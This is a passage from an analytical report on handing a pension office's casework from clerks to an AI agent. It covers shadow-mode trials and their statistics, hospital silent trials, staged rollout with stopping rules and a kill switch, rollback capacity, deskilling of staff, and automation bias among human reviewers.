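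Even these separate counts can mislead if the office treats the old answers as correct, as *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) shows. The study compared two AI models, so it is evidence about how to judge a parallel run, not about how agents compare with staff.

Home-care agencies have to decide which caregivers to ask about each open shift. In the system Wang studied, a model makes a separate yes-or-no decision about every caregiver, up to 1,000 for one shift. Wang trained a smaller and cheaper model on 11,621 of the old model's recorded decisions and tested it on 880 others. The new model matched the old model's decisions 91.3% of the time. When the old model was given 150 of its own cases again, it repeated its earlier answer only 72.7% of the time.

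The more dangerous error, wrongly approving a caregiver, also seemed about as common with the new model as with the old. The new model approved 23.2% of the caregivers the old one had rejected, only slightly more than the 21.8% that the old model approved when it reviewed its own rejections again.

A professional scheduler then judged all 77 disagreements and a sample of 115 agreements, without knowing which model had given which answer. In the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the new model 48 times and the old one 29 times. But the new model had approved 27.3% of the caregivers the scheduler would have rejected, compared with 19.9% for the old model. Wang's published rates imply roughly these numbers of errors in the 880 cases:

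| Error, as judged by the scheduler | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a caregiver it should have rejected | 62 | 85 |
| Rejected a caregiver it should have approved | 56 | 14 |
| All errors | 118 | 99 |

The new model made fewer mistakes, with about 42 fewer wrong rejections but about 23 more wrong approvals. That doesn't settle whether the agencies should use it, because it is worse overall if a wrong approval does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A wrong approval could put an unsuitable person in a client's home, while a wrong rejection may mean only that one suitable caregiver gets no message.

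The same rates imply that both models were wrong in about 70 of the 803 cases where they agreed. A reviewer who looked only at the disagreements would have missed all of these errors.

The scheduler's answers are also an imperfect standard. Only one scheduler judged the cases, and Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when all of them are suitable, so some of the "wrong" approvals may reflect a difference in habit. The estimate for the agreed cases also depends on a small sample, with each agreed approval the scheduler examined standing for almost nine cases.

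### How many cases are enough?

A one-month parallel run has the same weakness as a one-month trial without the clerk's calls. At one fraud in 20,000 requests, the chance that the month contains none is

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 61%.

Most such runs would therefore never test the agent on this fraud. Even a six-month run of 60,000 requests would have only a 95% chance of including a case of it.

A general version of this calculation, the rule of three, tells an office how much a clean result is worth. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of cases. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

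(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 10,000 cases without a failure, the office can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At this volume, that could mean up to three stolen pensions a month, six times as many as the clerk's calls prevent. By the same rule, Wu's 26 quiet days are compatible with a false alarm as often as about one day in nine.

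Seeing one fraud wouldn't prove much either, because an agent that catches only half of all frauds has an even chance of catching it. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of frauds, the agent would have to catch 29 out of 29, since an agent that catches exactly 90% has just under a 5% chance of doing that. At one fraud in 20,000 requests, 29 frauds would take 580,000 requests, or nearly five years.

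Real frauds may also be less evenly spread than the formula assumes. If a gang steals a batch of identities and sends five requests at a time, the office will see one batch in every 100,000 requests. It would then need about 300,000 requests, or two and a half years, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one batch.

No office will run two processes for that long. An office could instead pool its results with other pension offices that use the same agent, plant seeded cases among the real ones, or give the agent old requests. Five years of files should contain about 30 frauds that the calls stopped, if the clerks recorded why they refused those requests. But old files contain only old methods of fraud, and the agent can't telephone a pensioner about a request from 2022, so the office would learn only whether the agent tried to call.

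### What silent trials in hospitals have caught

Much of the published experience with shadow mode comes from hospitals, where it is called a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes this as testing a model where it will be used, on current patients, without affecting their care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions and kept them from the doctors.

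The researchers scored the model by its AUROC, which is how often it would rank a randomly chosen blocked kidney above a randomly chosen unblocked one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The model had scored 0.90 on old images but scored 0.50 in the silent trial, because it classified all 523 kidneys as blocked.

The team first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger and their blockages were on different sides. Giving the model this information raised its score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. After the team converted them, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. Testing on more of the old images would not have revealed the fault, and finding it in live use would have meant giving doctors useless predictions about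 infants.

Subtler changes also hurt performance. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss their MRI appointments. In a 13-month silent trial covering 5,882 appointments, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.61. The mix of scans had changed, with prostate scans rising from 2–3% of appointments to 5%. The model's strongest predictor, an appointment reason of "None Given", had also become less common, falling from 13–15% of appointments in 2015–2019 to 5–6% by the time the hospital began to act on the predictions. A pension office could worsen an agent's performance in the same way by redesigning a form, even if the software stayed the same.

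*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that is closer to an office agent. It uses several AI agents to read doctors' notes and find side effects of cancer immunotherapy, grade their severity and record whether the doctor blamed the treatment. On old notes, the system's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.92 for detecting current side effects. Over three months of silent running on 884 new notes, it scored 0.72, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the second also covered severity, cause and certainty. Its severity grades matched those of human reviewers in 62% of the notes.

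Gallifant and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, a search for 779 keywords. It detected side effects about as well as some of the language models, but it could not grade those effects. A comparison like this takes little work and helps an office tell whether its agent is exercising judgment or only responding to obvious words.

Hospitals have not agreed on how to run silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found no clear guidelines and huge variation in methods and measures. Comparing two published trials therefore requires checking what each one counted as success.

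### Outcomes that nobody sees

In a shadow-mode run, only the clerks' decisions take effect. If a clerk approves a thief's request, the pensioner eventually complains and the office learns that the request was fraudulent. If she refuses a request, no money moves, and the office may never find out whether the request was genuine. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. Lenders face it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

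Suppose the agent would have approved 60 of the 300 requests that the clerks refused. These 60 matter most because approving them could let thieves in, but the office has no outcomes for them. The agent looks reckless if the office assumes the clerks were right about all 60 and safe if it leaves them out, and the data alone can't show which view is closer to the truth.

The kidney trial had a similar weakness. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons eventually operated on it. If a surgeon operated on an infant who would have recovered anyway, a correct prediction of recovery counted as an error. The trial therefore partly measured how well the model predicted the surgeons' decisions.

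Some outcomes can be observed in every case. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial of a model that predicted how long children would stay in hospital. Because every admission ends, the researchers could compare the prediction with the actual stay for all 1,052 admissions. Doctors' decisions still influence when a child goes home, but no group of patients is missing from the results.

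The pension office can solve much of the problem by calling all 60 pensioners on the numbers in their files. In most cases, it will learn who sent the request. It can also compare clerks. If requests reach clerks at random and one clerk refuses 1% while another refuses 5%, the office can learn from the lenient clerk's approvals what happens to some of the requests the strict clerk would have refused. It can't learn anything this way about requests that every clerk would refuse.

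A lender can also approve a small random sample of doubtful applicants for small loans and see who repays. The pension office can't do that, because it would be risking somebody else's income.

### What an agent in shadow mode never meets

Many of an agent's decisions are to ask for more information. Suppose it wants to ask a pensioner for a bank statement, but the clerk approves the pensioner's request immediately. In shadow mode nobody sends the agent's letter, so no reply comes and nobody learns what the agent would have done with it. Once the agent departs from what the clerk did, the rest of its case is hypothetical. Shadow mode therefore suits a task with a single decision, such as grading a note, far better than one that depends on correspondence.

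In shadow mode, the agent also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If a live agent wrongly changed a pensioner's account in March, it would face a returned payment and an angry pensioner in April. A shadow agent's April file shows the clerk's correct decision, so the agent always works from records that people have kept in order. Thieves also can't learn which wording gets past the agent, because it never moves any money.

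Running the processes side by side doesn't even test whether the new one's decisions take effect. When Wu prepared to take the monitoring program out of shadow mode, it turned out that the setting for doing so had never been connected. After Wu repaired it, alarms now affected the system's quality scores, according to the first live day's report, but the software actually added them too late to change the scores. The quiet weeks in shadow mode could not have exposed either fault, because alarms were not supposed to have any effect then.

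People's behavior also changes once they can see an AI's answers. Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent trial with an experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's help. The help cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. It also raised the staff's agreement with one another on the severity of current side effects from between 0.22 and 0.51 to between 0.82 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They were somewhat more likely to get every detail of an entry right, but their severity grades didn't clearly become more accurate. People who see the same suggestion can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and a silent trial can't measure that because it hides the suggestions.

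*AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a safe way to study a model's behavior, and argues that the model's effect on patients needs a separate test, ideally a randomized trial. In such a trial, the pension office would randomly assign live requests to the agent or the clerks, then compare stolen payments, wrongful refusals and delays between the two groups.

The result of any parallel run also goes out of date. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) points out that a system can pass its tests and later get worse because the supplier updates the model, or because someone changes the instructions or the documents it consults, even though the host software may look exactly the same. An office should keep the cases from its parallel run, especially the disputed ones with the judge's answers, and repeat them after every such change. If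 developers use the stored cases to adjust the agent, the office will need new ones, since the agent may improve on those cases without improving on others.

### What financial supervisors ask for

US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, recommended a form of parallel run called "parallel outcomes analysis". When a bank adjusts a model, it tests the forecasts of both the original and the adjusted version against what happened. This is a stronger test than comparing the two sets of forecasts, because it can show that both were wrong. It works well for forecasts of loan losses, where the outcome is eventually known, and less well for a clerk's refusals, where it may not be.

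The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking agencies, replaced that guidance on April 17. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, says that banks generally validate a model before first using it, and it describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. In urgent cases, a bank may use a model before validating it, with limits or closer monitoring. The text doesn't mention parallel runs, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the guidance.

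In a footnote, it also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for them. In July, the consulting firm CRA noted in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the agencies planned to request information about both. A US bank that hands payment checks to an agent therefore has to design its own test, though both the old and new guidance would be sensible starting points.

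Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice to help firms apply the existing rules. According to a law firm's summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the examples cover how firms treat customers, their governance and accountability, and their ability to keep services running. The law firm advises financial firms to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

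The FCA also helps selected firms test AI on the real market. The FCA's *AI Live Testing* (2025) describes how these firms work with its technical staff to develop, assess and deploy their systems. One aim of the program is to explore "output-driven validation", which roughly means judging a system by its results. Eight firms, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-data company Experian, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include AI agents, according to Financial IT's *FCA Announces Second Cohort for AI Live Testing* (2026).

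Live testing can show how customers and criminals respond, which shadow mode cannot, but any mistakes can harm real customers. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It would be especially useful if it reported how many wrong decisions the firms' old processes made on similar cases, because the AI's error rate alone can't show whether a safeguard has been lost.

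## How can authority be transferred in stages, with a way back?

Shadow mode leaves much about the agent untested, so eventually the pension office has to let it act on real requests. The office can limit any damage by giving the agent a small part of the work first and making sure the clerks can take that part back.

### Ways to divide the work

| Divide by | Example | Dangers that appear early | Dangers that stay hidden |
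|---|---|---|---|
| Type of case | Changes of address first, bank accounts last | Lost requests and faulty connections to other software | Fraud, which mostly concerns bank accounts |
| Value at stake | Pensions under $500 a month first | Everyday mistakes, at little cost to the office | Thieves who pick large pensions |
| Reversibility | Monthly payments first, lump sums last | Mistakes that the office can still correct | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
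| Region | One district first | Faults anywhere from the first letter to the payment | Problems of people elsewhere, such as pensioners abroad |
| Share of cases | A random 5% of pensioners first | Common faults in every kind of case | Rare faults, and trouble that starts only at full volume |

Dividing cases by type or value lets the agent start with easy work, but a good record on address changes is weak evidence of how it will handle changes to bank accounts. The clerks will also look slower than they used to, because they are left with the hard cases. A small pension may be someone's whole income, so an error that costs the office $400 can leave a pensioner unable to buy food.

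Giving the agent a random share of the work allows the fairest comparison with the clerks. It is also the hardest division for thieves to exploit, because they can't choose which requests reach the agent. The office should assign pensioners at random, rather than individual requests, so that whichever process makes a decision also handles what follows from it. The office can still leave lump sums with the clerks until the last stage.

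### A staged plan for the pension office

Before the agent handles a live request, it must catch all 29 planted frauds in which the thief has genuine details, and the clerks must have taken back a full day's work in a rehearsal. The agent's share of the work then grows in stages.

| Stage | Agent's share | Length | Requests decided | Chance of at least one real fraud of the kind the calls stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
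| 1 | 5% | 2 months | 1,000 | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 3 months | 7,500 | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 3 months | 15,000 | 53% |
| All three | | 8 months | 23,500 | 69% |

The office pays pensions monthly, so a victim may not notice a theft for weeks. Managers therefore judge each stage six weeks after it ends and leave the agent's share unchanged until then, so the whole plan takes about a year. Even then, there is a 31% chance that the requests they have judged include no fraud of this kind, so the office has to keep using seeded frauds at every stage.

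As with the parallel run, managers should write the stopping conditions in advance. If the agent misses a seeded fraud, or a thief gets a pension because the agent skipped the telephone call, the clerks resume handling all bank account changes the same day. The agent also stops if the cases it escalates wait more than three days for a clerk.

Setting limits for more common harms takes some arithmetic. Suppose pensioners win five complaints for every 1,000 requests that clerks decide, and the office will stop the first stage at ten successful complaints. If the agent is exactly as good as the clerks, the office will still stop it about 3% of the time by chance. If the agent is twice as bad, the office will stop it only 54% of the time. In the second stage, the office would expect about 38 successful complaints and could stop at 50. The chance of stopping an agent as good as the clerks is again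 about 3%, but one twice as bad would almost certainly reach the limit. If the agent stays below the limit in the first stage, the office therefore has reason to try it on 25% of the work, but little reason to hand over all of it.

The plan also names the person who can stop the agent, such as the head of the complaints team, and a deputy for nights and holidays. She doesn't need to hold a meeting or provide proof first. She stops the agent by cancelling its permission to change accounts, which works whether or not the agent follows instructions. A second manager must agree before it restarts. She is not judged on the project's savings. In Canada's Phoenix project, by contrast, the executives in charge also reported on whether it was ready.

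Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that banks must decide before an incident who has this authority. It cites a survey of 230 US banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services to banks. Crosman (2026) reported the result in American Banker under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

The headline overstates the finding. Respondents named the area in which their bank was least prepared. About 34% chose procedures for shutting down a model and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators, which add up to the 72%. A bank can have a shutdown procedure and still consider it a weak point, and a bank that chose reporting may have no shutdown procedure at all. The survey shows that many bankers are worried, but not that most banks lack a way to stop a model.

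BriefGlance's *AI Security Lags* describes a poll by ISACA, an association for technology auditors and security staff. Of more than 3,400 respondents, 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, though some may have colleagues who do.

A quick way to stop the agent is useful only if somebody notices the fault. In *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, Meghji describes the worst case as a model that makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. The limit on complaints would catch only some of these errors, so the office also needs to recheck a random sample of finished cases.

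### What the way back needs

Stopping the agent doesn't reverse the decisions it has already made. If the office discovers a fault six weeks into the second stage, the agent will already have decided 3,750 requests. Rechecking them at ten minutes each would take 625 hours, or about a month of full-time work for four clerks. Somebody also has to handle new requests, and the office's ability to do this without the agent starts to decline at the cutover.

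| What rollback needs | How it decays | What slows the decay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Clerks retire or move to other jobs, and nobody trains successors. | Keep a minimum number and give them live cases. |
| Access | Passwords and licenses expire, and the old software misses updates. | Pay for the licenses and have clerks log in every month. |
| Current records | The old files are out of date from the first day. | Copy every change back each night and reconcile the two sets. |
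| Legal authority | Officials' powers to decide cases lapse, or the contract for the old system ends. | Renew the powers and keep a right to extend the contract. |
| Rehearsal | The last drill involved people and software that have since changed. | Repeat the drill every three months. |

Records go out of date fastest. At 10,000 requests a month, the agent changes up to about 480 accounts each working day. If nobody copies those changes into the old files, returning to those files after one week would send up to 2,400 pensions to accounts their owners no longer use.

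Staff are the hardest to replace. Suppose 20 clerks each decided 500 requests a month, and the office keeps four of them. After a rollback, those four could decide 2,000 requests a month, and the backlog would grow by 8,000 a month. The office has to choose in advance which requests can wait. It might let the agent keep handling changes of address and give the clerks only the bank account changes for people whose next payment would otherwise fail. TSB had no such choice, because it had given notice to leave Lloyds' platform before its new one launched.

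*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research laboratory at the Spanish bank Santander, describes a protocol that tries to measure this loss. It calculates the share of a process's working time taken up by automated steps. A share of 80% or more triggers a warning, on the grounds that manual fallbacks deteriorate and reversal becomes more expensive. If a request takes 12 minutes of work and the clerks keep only a two-minute telephone call, the share is 10/12, or 83%.

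The protocol cancels the warning if a regulator requires a person at any step. This seems too generous, because a person legally required to approve a decision may not know how to do the rest of the work. The laboratory applied the protocol to simplified job profiles, not real rollbacks, so the 80% limit is still a guess.

### Canada's second attempt

Canada's replacement of its Phoenix payroll system with Dayforce is the largest current example of a government paying to keep a way back, although Dayforce is ordinary payroll software, not an AI agent. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, lists "reducing capacity too early" among the mistakes made with Phoenix. It plans to move about 100 departments and agencies to Dayforce, starting with three organizations in 2027 and continuing in three larger waves.

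An organization must test the system with its users and check its own data before joining. Public Services and Procurement Canada reports that the department began running pay in both systems and comparing the results in November 2025, and was testing with real employee data by August 2026.

The department planned to keep both systems running until everyone had moved. In May 2026 the deputy minister, Arianne Reza, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts that this would provide "a backstop" (*Evidence*, 2026). But running both systems requires two sets of specialists. In January 2026 the department had already moved the end of the project from 2034 to March 2031, partly to limit the cost and complexity of running both. When a committee member asked what that would cost, Reza said the department was still working it out.

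The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) concluded that officials were managing the project soundly overall, but warned about the shorter schedule. The department may have less time to test and stabilize Dayforce between waves, and so fewer chances to correct faults. It may not clear its backlog of pay requests, so old errors could move into the new system. The backlog stood at more than 233,000 requests in September 2025, and two thirds were over a year old. Other departments may have too little time to prepare their data and train their staff.

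The order of the waves also creates a risk, because a smooth first wave would make the later ones look easier than they are. Departments join when they are ready, and officials have concentrated on clearing the backlogs of those going first. Over six months, the backlog fell by 61% at one of the first organizations and 44% at another, compared with 21% everywhere else. None of the first three runs prisons or coast guard ships, which have complicated shifts, although an earlier study did test Dayforce on shift work. The department says it will move to each new phase only when organizations are ready, but it set the new end date before the first wave had begun.

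### Do people lose the skill?

Clerks who stay on the payroll may still get worse at the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

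The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

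A comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and changes in patient mix as other possible explanations.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the drop but described it as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practice less at what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other tasks. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses.

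A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but their rate afterward did not differ significantly from their starting rate.

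The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so a loss of attention could be real but temporary. The Norwegian trial was also too small to exclude a moderate loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a drop to about 23%. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve in that time anyway, which could hide a loss.

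All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, whereas clerks whose work goes to an agent stop doing it altogether. The clerks could therefore lose more skill than either group of doctors, but these studies can't show how much.

### Keeping some cases with people

The simplest protection is never to hand over everything. Suppose the pension office keeps a random 2% of requests, or 200 a month, for its four remaining clerks. Each clerk then handles two or three a day, from opening the letter to changing the account. This should keep them familiar with the forms, the software and what an ordinary request looks like, though nobody has measured how many cases a clerk needs for that. At ten minutes per request, this takes the four clerks about 33 hours a month in total.

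These requests are too few to show whether the rare fraud is getting through. If one request in 20,000 is fraudulent, a fraud would appear among them about once in 100 months. To expect one a year, the clerks would have to keep 1,667 requests a month, or 17% of the total. The office therefore has to measure the safeguard against fraud by counting thefts across all 10,000 monthly requests and testing the agent with seeded frauds. The 2% of requests kept by clerks are more useful for measuring common problems. If clerks make small errors in 2% of the requests they handle, a year of held-back cases will contain about 48 errors, enough for a rough comparison with the agent.

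The office could also plant two frauds a month among the clerks' own 200 requests. That would make fraud 200 times as common as in reality, so the clerks would become unusually suspicious. They would get good practice, but managers would overestimate how well they perform on an ordinary day.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure performance separately with and without it. The pension office could do this one day every three months and use the same day as its rollback drill. Four clerks would get through about 100 of the day's 480 requests, and managers would learn what a real rollback would be like while they could still switch the AI back on the next morning.

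### When the model changes

The office should treat an update to the underlying AI model as a new cutover, because it changes what makes the decisions even if the agent keeps its name, instructions and interface. DiSorbo and Ju found that even two models from the same maker can differ greatly in how readily they escalate.

The office should rerun the cases stored from the parallel run and also plant new test frauds. It should check that the agent still makes the telephone call, waits for an answer and writes the change to both sets of records. It should also test whether the agent gives the same answer when a request is reworded. Then somebody should order the agent to skip the calls because the office is busy, and see whether it refuses and whether anyone learns of the refusal.

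The share of escalated cases needs its own check. If the old model escalated 5% of requests and the new one escalates 15%, the clerks will receive 1,500 a month instead of 500. The new model may well be more careful, but the clerks' queue would soon grow long enough to meet the condition for stopping the model.

After these tests, the new model can take 5% of requests while the old one handles the rest. This costs much less than the first transfer, because both are software and the office can run them on the same requests. Rollback is also quicker if the supplier still offers the old model. The contract should require notice of any change and a period in which both versions are available. Without that overlap, the office could only go back to using the four clerks.

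Changing the agent's instructions or the documents it consults also calls for testing it again on the stored cases and seeded frauds. The Santander protocol specifies a review of automated work every three months. That is sensible for slow changes, but a supplier may update a model the day after a review.

### When waiting does harm

A staged transfer leaves most people with the old process for longer, which is bad for them if the new one is better. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found an adenoma in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without. If that difference held everywhere, a hospital that withheld AI from 1,000 patients would find adenomas in 125 fewer of them. Some of those growths would become cancer, though most would not.

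The benefit is less certain than this result suggests. In Denmark the experienced doctors gained significantly from AI and the others did not, while in Norway it was the other way round. The Polish researchers also note that many observational studies have found no benefit, and they raise the possibility that doctors who use AI on some days become less attentive on the others. If so, a partial transfer could leave patients examined without AI with worse care than before, and the trials exaggerate what AI adds. The pension office should therefore compare its clerks' results with their own earlier results as well as with the agent's.

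Finishing the rollout three years sooner could also spare many of Canada's public servants trouble, since 29% of them had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. But about two thirds of the errors that auditors examined came from data entry mistakes, and a faster rollout helps with those only if Dayforce or better training prevents them.

The pension office can estimate when caution stops being worthwhile. Suppose that giving the agent the remaining requests would prevent $6,000 of harm a month if it is better than the clerks and cause $20,000 of harm a month if it is worse. Let *q* be the chance that it is worse. Holding back for another month costs less, on average, when

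*q* × 20,000 > (1 − *q*) × 6,000,

which is true when *q* is above about 23%. Early on, the office may well think the risk is that high. After two clean stages and a good result on the seeded frauds, it probably won't, and a further delay would need a better reason than habit. The calculation assumes that the office can still reverse its decision. If moving the last requests means dismissing the last clerks, mistakes will last longer and the $20,000 is too low.

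The answer also differs between kinds of work in the same office. If widows wait ten weeks for a first payment because the clerks are behind, the agent should start with those claims, since a mistaken payment is usually easier to put right than ten weeks without income. Changes of bank account can be handed over later, because the clerks already finish them in a day.

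## Does human review preserve the old safeguards?

As the agent takes over more requests, the pension office could keep a person involved in every decision by having two former clerks approve what the agent proposes. Many organizations do something similar. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. This arrangement may not preserve the old safeguards, even though the same people still look at the same requests, because approving a decision is a different job from making one.

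A clerk who handles a request herself has to read the letter and compare it with the file before reaching a conclusion, which is how she comes across the typed email and the new mobile number. A reviewer starts with the agent's one-line conclusion. To find a reason to disagree, she would have to open the letter and the file, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her. She would rarely find a reason, because each reviewer handles 5,000 requests a month and only one in 20,000 is fraudulent, so she would see a fraud about once every four months.

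### Under two minutes a request

The office receives about 500 requests a day. Two reviewers working seven and a half hours each have 900 minutes between them, or 1.8 minutes per request. The telephone call alone takes two minutes, so they could not call every pensioner even if they did nothing else. If they examined requests properly, at ten minutes each, they would finish 90 a day, or 18% of the total.

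At $2 a call, calling everyone would also cost the office $40,000 to stop one theft of $4,000. The clerk's calls were worthwhile because she made them only when a request looked odd. The reviewer therefore needs to see what makes a request odd, which a summary tends to leave out.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how much checking is worthwhile. Let *e* be the share of the agent's results that contain an error, *k* the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, *r* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the cost of missing it, also in minutes. Checking pays only if

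*e* > *k* / (*c* − *r*).

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85%. As long as the agent's error rate is above that threshold, a reviewer who follows the rule lets errors through at the same rate however good the agent is. If the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer spends less time checking, but about 0.85% of finished cases still contain an error, so the better agent saves the office time without making its decisions safer.

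The formula assumes that the reviewer knows the agent's real error rate. If she thinks the rate is a tenth of what it is, she can miss up to ten times as many errors. She also finishes sooner, so a manager who looked only at her speed would think the review had improved.

### Experiments on automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the research and explains that this bias leads people to follow wrong advice and overlook problems the machine did not flag.

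Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

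An October 2026 experiment more closely resembles an office where an agent does the whole task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

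Participants caught half of the hidden defects (12 of 24) when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, they caught only one of 11. The second figure is a weak estimate because it comes from six people, but it suggests that alertness after a failure can fade quickly. A reviewer at the pension office might approve thousands of correct decisions between two frauds.

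The clerk telephones because she realizes she doesn't know who sent the request. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose these questions because the AI nearly always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%.

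When the advice appeared automatically, as it would on a reviewer's screen, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. Paying them ten cents for each right answer and charging them ten cents for each wrong one helped slightly. They then declined 7% of the questions with the advice and 39% without it. Film trivia matters much less than somebody's pension, and a professional might be more careful, but the result suggests that an answer on the screen can remove the doubt that leads to a call.

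How much effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects human review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If approving a request takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form, the office is discouraging reviewers from rejecting requests they should reject.

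### Reviewers who do disagree

People outside these experiments often reject what a machine recommends. US judges followed one tool's assessments of defendants' risk about 70% of the time, according to the review *Man and machine* (2026). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which Kentucky judges changed their decisions when a risk tool was introduced but later drifted back toward their old habits.

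People can reject an AI's advice often and still miss its mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's research center, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased, and their rejections did not single out the discriminatory advice. *Man and machine* also cites a study of sentencing in which a defendant's race, age and employment predicted when judges would depart from a tool's advice.

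A real-world trial offers more encouraging evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who received a chatbot's report on their patients with notes by doctors who did not. The researchers could hardly tell the two sets apart and concluded that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The comparison doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake in a report.

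AI can also make review more accurate if it helps people find the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for reviewing debt cases that the debtor has not contested. The tool cited the passages on which it based each answer. With its help, reviewers worked faster, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on average, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed.

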